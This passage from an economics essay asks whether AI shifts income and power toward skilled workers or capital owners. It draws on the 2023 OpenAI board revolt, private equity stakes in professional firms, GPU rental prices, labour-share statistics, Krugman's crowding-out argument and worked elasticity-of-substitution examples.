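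These researchers can refuse any one investor because several are competing for them, but they still depend on capital owners because training leading models costs billions of dollars in compute. If the large technology companies and funds stopped competing, or decided that a dozen other people could do the same work, the offers would shrink.

### The revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no votes on that board. Three days later Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him unless the directors brought him back and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Within five days of his dismissal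 Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The employees' power came partly from their skill. As in the earlier example of a team that threatens to leave together, OpenAI could not have replaced 700 people at once, and without them the board would have had models that nobody knew how to improve.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to resign credible. Microsoft had the compute, the money for salaries and the right to use OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued much of their work there. They also had other choices, since the head of the software company Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. But hundreds of people leaving for different employers could not have rebuilt the team, and each would have had to worry about whether the others would go.

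Equity gave OpenAI's employees a reason to act. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. But resigning would have destroyed the same wealth, so equity also gave them a reason not to carry out their threat to resign. Equity probably explains why so many employees wanted Altman back better than it explains why the board gave in.

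The employees' power therefore seems to have rested mainly on their collective skill and on a capital owner willing to hire them all. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had no financial stake in OpenAI. The fourth, Sutskever, had one, but he changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Microsoft, the largest investor, also sided with the employees. The revolt shows that skilled people and capital owners together can overrule a board that neither group supports, but it leaves open what would have happened if Microsoft had wanted Altman gone. The employees gained no seats on the new board.

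### Partnerships that sell to investors

In many law, accounting and consulting firms, skilled people already own the business as partners. They share the profits, choose their leaders and usually give up their stake when they retire. These firms should have little need for outside owners if AI makes expertise scarcer than capital, but outside owners should become more common if AI requires large investments or makes a firm's knowledge easier to separate from its partners.

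Private equity investors have bought into several large American accounting firms. TowerBrook invested in EisnerAmper in 2021, and in 2024 private equity investors bought large stakes in Baker Tilly and in the American business of Grant Thornton. American rules require licensed accountants to control firms that carry out audits, so these deals split the firm in two. The partners keep the audit business, and investors buy into the part that sells tax advice and consulting.

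Law firms have changed less because most American states allow only lawyers to own them. Arizona dropped this rule in 2021, and England and Wales began to license firms with outside owners a decade earlier. In other states, investors can buy a separate company that provides a law firm with technology, staff and offices for a fee. McDermott Will & Schulte, a large American law firm, confirmed in late 2025 that it had discussed outside investment. In consulting, partners still own McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, while Accenture has had public shareholders since 2001.

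AI costs can't have started this trend, because the EisnerAmper deal came more than a year before ChatGPT. Accounting firms also wanted money to pay retiring partners and buy smaller rivals. But AI could add to the need for outside money, since partnerships are badly suited to long investments. Suppose an AI system costs each partner $500,000 this year and then raises each partner's income by $100,000 a year for ten years. A partner who stays all ten years gains $500,000, but one who retires after three loses $200,000 and has good reason to vote against buying the system. An outside investor can pay for the system now in return for part of the later profits.

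Investment banks faced a similar problem before AI. Goldman Sachs had been a partnership for most of its 130 years when it sold shares to the public in 1999, partly because it had come to need more permanent capital than its partners could provide. Its bankers' skills were still valuable, and the sale made many of them very rich, but later generations worked for a company owned mostly by outside shareholders.

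A high price for a partnership can be a bad sign for the skilled people who succeed the sellers. Suppose a partner earns $1 million a year and permanently gives up $200,000 of it in exchange for $2 million. If she retires in five years, she comes out $1 million ahead, before tax and interest. The investor profits only if the firm keeps earning that $200,000 after she leaves, so her clients and methods must stay with the firm. Investors who pay such prices are betting that much of a professional firm's value now stays when its professionals leave.

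## What the owners of compute and other capital receive

Share sales leave out what a company pays for AI, and they cover only a small part of the economy's capital. To find out whether capital owners as a group are losing economic power, we also need to know what owners of compute earn and how much of national income goes to capital.

### What a chip earns

Most AI runs on chips called GPUs, which cloud companies buy mainly from Nvidia and rent out by the hour. Computer hardware usually loses value quickly, but Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, still rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to the transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median price providers advertised was $3.53. At $2.74, a chip rented out every hour of the year brings in about $24,000 before electricity and other costs, compared with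 the price of a new one, which used to be around $30,000.

Rental prices for AI chips were rising in early autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). In November Nvidia told investors that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary. Nvidia has an interest in making demand look strong, however, and by the end of the month The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. In the week to 28 November, the price of one newer chip, the B200, rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while that of another, the B300, fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to estimates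 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

High rents alone don't show that compute is scarce, because machines can be expensive even when there are more of them than people can supervise. Another sign is what stops people from using more agents. Anthropic's employees already run agents that produce more than they can read, so their limit seems to be attention, and compute is abundant for them. For people who pay market prices, the limit may well be cost.

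The supply of compute also depends on inputs other than GPUs. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that AI demand has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips, which has made electronics more expensive for consumers. The International Energy Agency said in November 2026 that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting the growth of data centres, according to Asianet Newsable. The owners of scarce inputs can take part of the rent, so a data centre's owner may have to share income with a memory maker or a landowner with a grid connection.

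In its financial year to January 2025, Nvidia made a profit of about $73 billion on revenue of $130 billion. CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out, lost $863 million in 2024 on revenue of $1.9 billion. Owning compute is not always profitable, because the buyers of chips compete with each other and many borrow heavily.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Fortune, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Major AI companies used to pay for such investment almost entirely out of past profits. In late 2025 their capital spending began to exceed the cash from their operations, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt, Liberty Street Economics reports.

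Galbraith conceded that power could shift back to capital if companies had to rely on lenders again. Companies that build AI now have to, though most of those that only use it do not.

### What it costs to direct agents

In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 a year, more than four times the $133,000 that the median American software developer earned in 2024. The same $2,400 would rent about 36 H100s for 24 hours. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models, so its bill is presumably lower, but an outsider working the same way would have to pay the list price.

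Prices for a given amount of AI work are falling fast. DoNews reports that, according to Nvidia's finance chief, the cost of producing a token has fallen by nearly 60 percent since May, and that cheaper tokens have led customers to use more compute. If the price falls by 60 percent and customers use three times as many tokens, they spend 20 percent more. The owners of AI can therefore earn high incomes even when AI is cheap.

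Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limits what the owners of the best models can charge. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent but cost ten times as much, according to The Rundown AI.

The better model to buy depends on how much it costs to fix a failure. Suppose Ergo costs $1 per task and Opus $10, and each failure takes $100 worth of an expert's time to fix. Including repairs, Ergo costs an average of $36 per task and Opus $25. If a repair costs $20, Ergo is cheaper, at $8 against $13. The two models cost the same when a repair costs $45.

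At $100 per repair, Anthropic could raise its price from $10 to almost $21 before customers did better with Ergo. So when experts' time becomes more expensive, the owner of the best model can also charge more, as long as that model saves experts' time. The incomes of experts and capital owners can therefore rise together, and some of the money that customers pay to avoid errors goes to capital owners.

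### Whether independents can rent the same AI

A freelancer can use many of the same models as a multinational, usually at the same list price, though large customers can often negotiate discounts. The leading developers also use stronger models that they haven't released to outsiders.

*Agentic Inequality* distinguishes three ways access to AI agents can differ: whether someone can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many they can run. An agent may need access to private databases and other companies' software, so two people with the same model can have agents of very different quality. Open-weight models give users more control, but users then need their own compute and engineers. The paper predicts that most people will have basic agents, while high prices may keep individuals and small firms from running large groups of them.

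Running many agents also takes money up front. Suppose an independent consultant needs $2,400 of AI a day for a project that takes 40 working days. The client pays $150,000 if the work succeeds and nothing if it fails, and it succeeds four times in five. The AI costs $96,000, so she makes $24,000 on average, but one time in five she loses $96,000. A firm that runs 50 such projects can expect about 10 failures and a total gain of $1.2 million. Few individuals could take the risk, even if they directed agents as well as the firm does. The consultant may be better off working for the firm, which can then keep part of the gain in return for its capital.

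Most professionals use far less AI than an OpenAI researcher, and someone who spends $200 a month on it doesn't need an investor. If the cost of a given task keeps falling, independent professionals should be able to afford more of the tasks that are expensive today. But large firms can use the same savings to run more agents, so independents may not catch up in markets where whoever runs the most agents wins.

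### A long fall in the labour share

American workers' part of national income is at a record low on two official measures:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits, as a share of gross domestic income | 58% in 1980; 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025 | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Labour share in nonfarm businesses | 63.9% in early 2000; 53.7% in early 2026 | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 |

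Gross domestic income is all the income from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the latest figure for workers' share of it, and adds that 2026 may become the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The earlier figures in that row come from Briefly's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. For nonfarm businesses, the latest figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and the earlier ones from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The nonfarm measure leaves out government, non-profit organisations and households, and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work.

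Most of the fall in labour's share of income came before AI could have caused it. Haver Analytics, using a measure that excludes certain taxes, finds that the share fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. It finds no further fall due to AI in data up to early 2026.

Employees' share of gross domestic income seems to have dropped by 1.8 percentage points in the past year, after falling 6.6 points in the previous 45 years. But in September 2026 government statisticians revised the accounts going back to 2021, so part of the past year's drop may come from comparing old data with new.

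Inflation may also have lowered the labour share, which falls when hourly pay rises more slowly than the value of what people produce in an hour. That value depends on both productivity and prices. In the year to the third quarter, nonfarm businesses' hourly pay rose 4.5 percent and output per hour rose 2.1 percent, so the labour share would have stayed the same if the businesses' prices had risen about 2.4 percent. Consumer prices rose about 3.5 percent. If the businesses' own prices rose equally fast, the labour share fell by about 0.6 points over the year, even though hourly pay rose 1 percent after inflation.

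Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent gap between pay and profits mainly to ordinary automation, slower hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far mostly concentrated the gains in fewer firms, and he does not think there is a floor to how far the labour share could fall (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*).

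Concentration can lower the labour share even if no firm changes how it divides its income. Suppose one firm pays workers 70 percent of its income and another, with more machines, pays them 40 percent. If the firms have equal incomes, the labour share is 55 percent. If the second grows until it earns 60 percent of their combined income, the labour share falls to 52 percent. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026), a New York Fed study, found that such shifts contributed about as much to changes in the labour share after the pandemic as in earlier periods. The labour share also moved with the business cycle much as before. The recent fall therefore looks more like a continuation of the earlier decline than the start of a new trend.

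Capital owners receive only part of the income that doesn't go to employees. About a sixth of gross domestic income covers the wear on buildings, equipment and software. AI chips lose value within a few years, so an economy with more of them needs to set aside more income to replace them. Some of the remaining non-wage income goes to self-employed people, and some goes to the government as sales taxes and tariffs. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, points out that the government received part of the recent rise in non-wage income.

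American corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP. The national accounts show no sign that capital owners as a group are losing ground.

### Does AI investment crowd out jobs?

The economist Paul Krugman thinks the money going into AI is already weakening workers, whether or not AI can do their jobs. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (October 2026), he argued that spending on data centres is crowding out other investment. When the economy is near full employment, most available savings are already in use, so AI companies that want to borrow more push up interest rates, and other borrowers cancel projects. Data centres also compete with other industries for electricity and chips.

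Higher interest rates raise the yearly cost of an asset more when it is paid off over a longer period. If the rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, the yearly cost of a building paid off over 40 years rises by 29 percent, but that of chips paid off over four years rises by only 5 percent. This helps explain why data centre spending has kept growing while other investment, such as housing, has weakened.

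In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman estimates how spending on data centres affects workers. A large data centre costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, so the same money would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere. Krugman cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies will spend over $10 trillion on data centres through 2032, and concludes that this capital will employ roughly ten million fewer people than it would in other uses. (Dividing $10 trillion by $700,000 gives about 14 million.) He expects the lower demand for labour to hold down wages and give capital owners more power, rather than to add ten million people to unemployment.

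The ten million may be much too high, because the $700,000 is an average over fixed assets of all kinds. If data centres crowd out housing, for example, few permanent jobs disappear, because a finished block of flats employs hardly anyone. A data centre also affects jobs at its customers, which may hire more people because AI makes them more productive, or fewer because AI replaces workers. Either effect could be far larger than the hundred or so jobs on site.

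Building data centres creates jobs too, but many of them are abroad. Roytburg reports that US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, recently ran at $450 billion a year, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023.

It is also hard to tell how much other investment AI has displaced. Krugman finds that since 2023, technology investment has risen while all other investment has fallen. But other causes could have held back investment in housing and factories, including high inflation, which also tends to raise interest rates. In the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too, mostly because foreigners supplied much of the money, and Krugman sees no such inflow now. If foreign money did flow in, or if unemployment rose, AI would displace less of other investment.

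Krugman changed his mind within months, and in June he was less pessimistic about capital gaining at labour's expense and more worried about AI's effect on the reward for traditionally valuable skills. Both worries count against the claim that AI shifts power to skilled people. If he is right about crowding out, some skilled people will also have less chance of starting their own firm because they can't find an investor or a loan.

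### When more AI lowers the labour share

Economists usually describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2 percent more AI per worker, σ is 2. In the standard model, which economists call CES, the income of AI's owners divided by the income of workers is proportional to

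(AI used / labour used)^((σ − 1)/σ).

If σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so more AI increases its owners' share. If σ is below 1, more AI reduces their share, because the price of AI falls by more than its quantity rises. If σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and the share stays the same.

Suppose workers start with 80 out of an income of 100 and AI's owners with 20, and the amount of AI then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same:

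| Elasticity | Total income | Workers | AI's owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth in AI | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 122 | 119 | 3 | 98% |
| 1 | 158 | 127 | 32 | 80% |
| 2 | 205 | 115 | 91 | 56% |

Workers earn more than before in every case. At an elasticity of substitution of 2, their pay rises by 43 percent, but the owners' income more than quadruples. At 0.5, the owners would have earned more with less AI, because machines that need people to be useful are worth little when there are too few people to work with them.

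Nobody knows the right elasticity for AI. Estimates for capital in general range from about 0.5 to 1.25. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites figures that suggest a higher value for AI. In 2024 and 2025, American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. Spending therefore multiplied by about 2.4 each year and output by about 21, so the cost per unit of output fell by almost 90 percent a year. If nothing else changed, the rise in spending implies an elasticity above 1, and putting these numbers into the formula gives about 1.4.

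That is a very rough estimate. Firms also spent more because they discovered new uses for AI, and developers bought much of the compute in the hope of income that may never come. But if the true figure is above 1, further growth in AI will tend to lower the labour share.

### Builders, users and people AI can replace

The model above treats all workers alike, so it can't tell us what happens to skilled people. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* divides workers by their relation to AI instead:

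| Workers | Examples | What happens to their wages as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to build AI | Machine learning engineers, system architects | Rise faster than total output |
| Replaceable by AI | Translators, routine coders, customer service staff | Fall |
| Neither | Doctors, teachers, many managers | Rise in line with total output |

In this model, AI is a product of labour. As in the earlier models, workers AI can replace can't earn more than it costs, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper to produce. The people who build AI gain because firms outside the AI industry also want to hire them and have to match what AI developers pay.

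While AI is gradually replacing workers, the ratio of builders' wages to replaceable workers' wages is proportional to *A*^(1/*c*), where *A* is the productivity of AI production and *c* is the share of its cost paid to builders. If *c* is one half, doubling *A* quadruples the ratio, so a builder who earned twice as much as a translator would earn eight times as much. Training more builders would not change the ratio, because the AI industry would hire them and produce more AI.

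Most people who direct AI don't build it. A doctor who uses AI to treat more patients belongs to the third group, so her pay grows with the economy and her share of income stays the same. This result depends heavily on the model's main equation, which gives each kind of input in the rest of the economy a constant share of income. However, other equations used in the paper produce similar patterns.

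The model also can't show workers gaining relative to capital owners. When AI developers compete, the model has no capital owners and all income goes to labour, so any increase in the builders' share comes out of other workers' share. If a monopolist sells the AI instead, it produces less than competing developers would, so builders' wages rise less and replaceable workers' wages fall less.

### Skilled people's income that counts as profit

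Official figures may understate what skilled people earn from their work, because some of it appears as profit. *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (Tabarrok, 2026) mentions this as one reason for interpreting the falling labour share cautiously.

Many American business owners run their own companies as pass-throughs, which means they pay tax on the profits as personal income. An owner who runs a consulting firm might pay herself a salary of $200,000 and take another $400,000 as profit, even if the firm would earn little without her. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick used tax records linking 11 million firms to their owners to study how much of this profit depends on the owner. They found that profits fell by about three quarters after an owner retired or died early.

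The consultant's accounts show $200,000 of labour income and $400,000 of profit. If three quarters of that profit is really pay for her work, she earns $500,000 from labour and $100,000 from capital. Dividing profits this way, Smith and colleagues concluded that the typical top earner in the United States gets most of her income from her own skills, contacts and reputation, not from financial capital. Many of these people own medium-sized firms such as car dealerships, medical practices and law firms. Three quarters may be somewhat too high, because an owner's death can also disrupt a business for reasons unrelated to her skill.

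In a later study, the same four economists estimated that the growth of pass-throughs accounts for about a third of the fall in the labour share of American corporations between 1978 and 2017. Part of the long decline therefore reflects skilled people receiving income from their work as profit instead of wages. This shift is less likely to explain a fall within a single year, unless many owners suddenly started taking more of their income as profit.

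Pay in shares causes a different problem. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $100,000 and later sells them for $300,000. The national accounts normally count the first $100,000 as wages. They leave out the other $200,000 because they don't treat a rise in an asset's price as income from production. However, they do count the company profits behind the higher share price as capital income. The labour share therefore includes little of the wealth of AI companies' employees, and it leaves out most of the gains of founders who keep their shares.

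*Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2023) reports that shares and options made up 36 percent of highly skilled workers' total pay in American manufacturing in recent data. Counting this pay as labour income reduces the fall in the industry's labour share since the 1980s by more than 30 percent, and nearly eliminates the fall in highly skilled workers' share. Other workers' share still fell a great deal.

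This comes closer than the ordinary labour share to comparing skilled people with capital owners. It suggests that highly skilled workers roughly kept their share of income for several decades while other workers lost some of theirs, mostly to capital. The data cover one industry and predate generative AI, so they can't show what people who direct AI are gaining now, but later tax records could help. Profits should fall by more than three quarters when an owner leaves if AI makes owners' judgement harder to replace, and by less if AI lets firms copy it.
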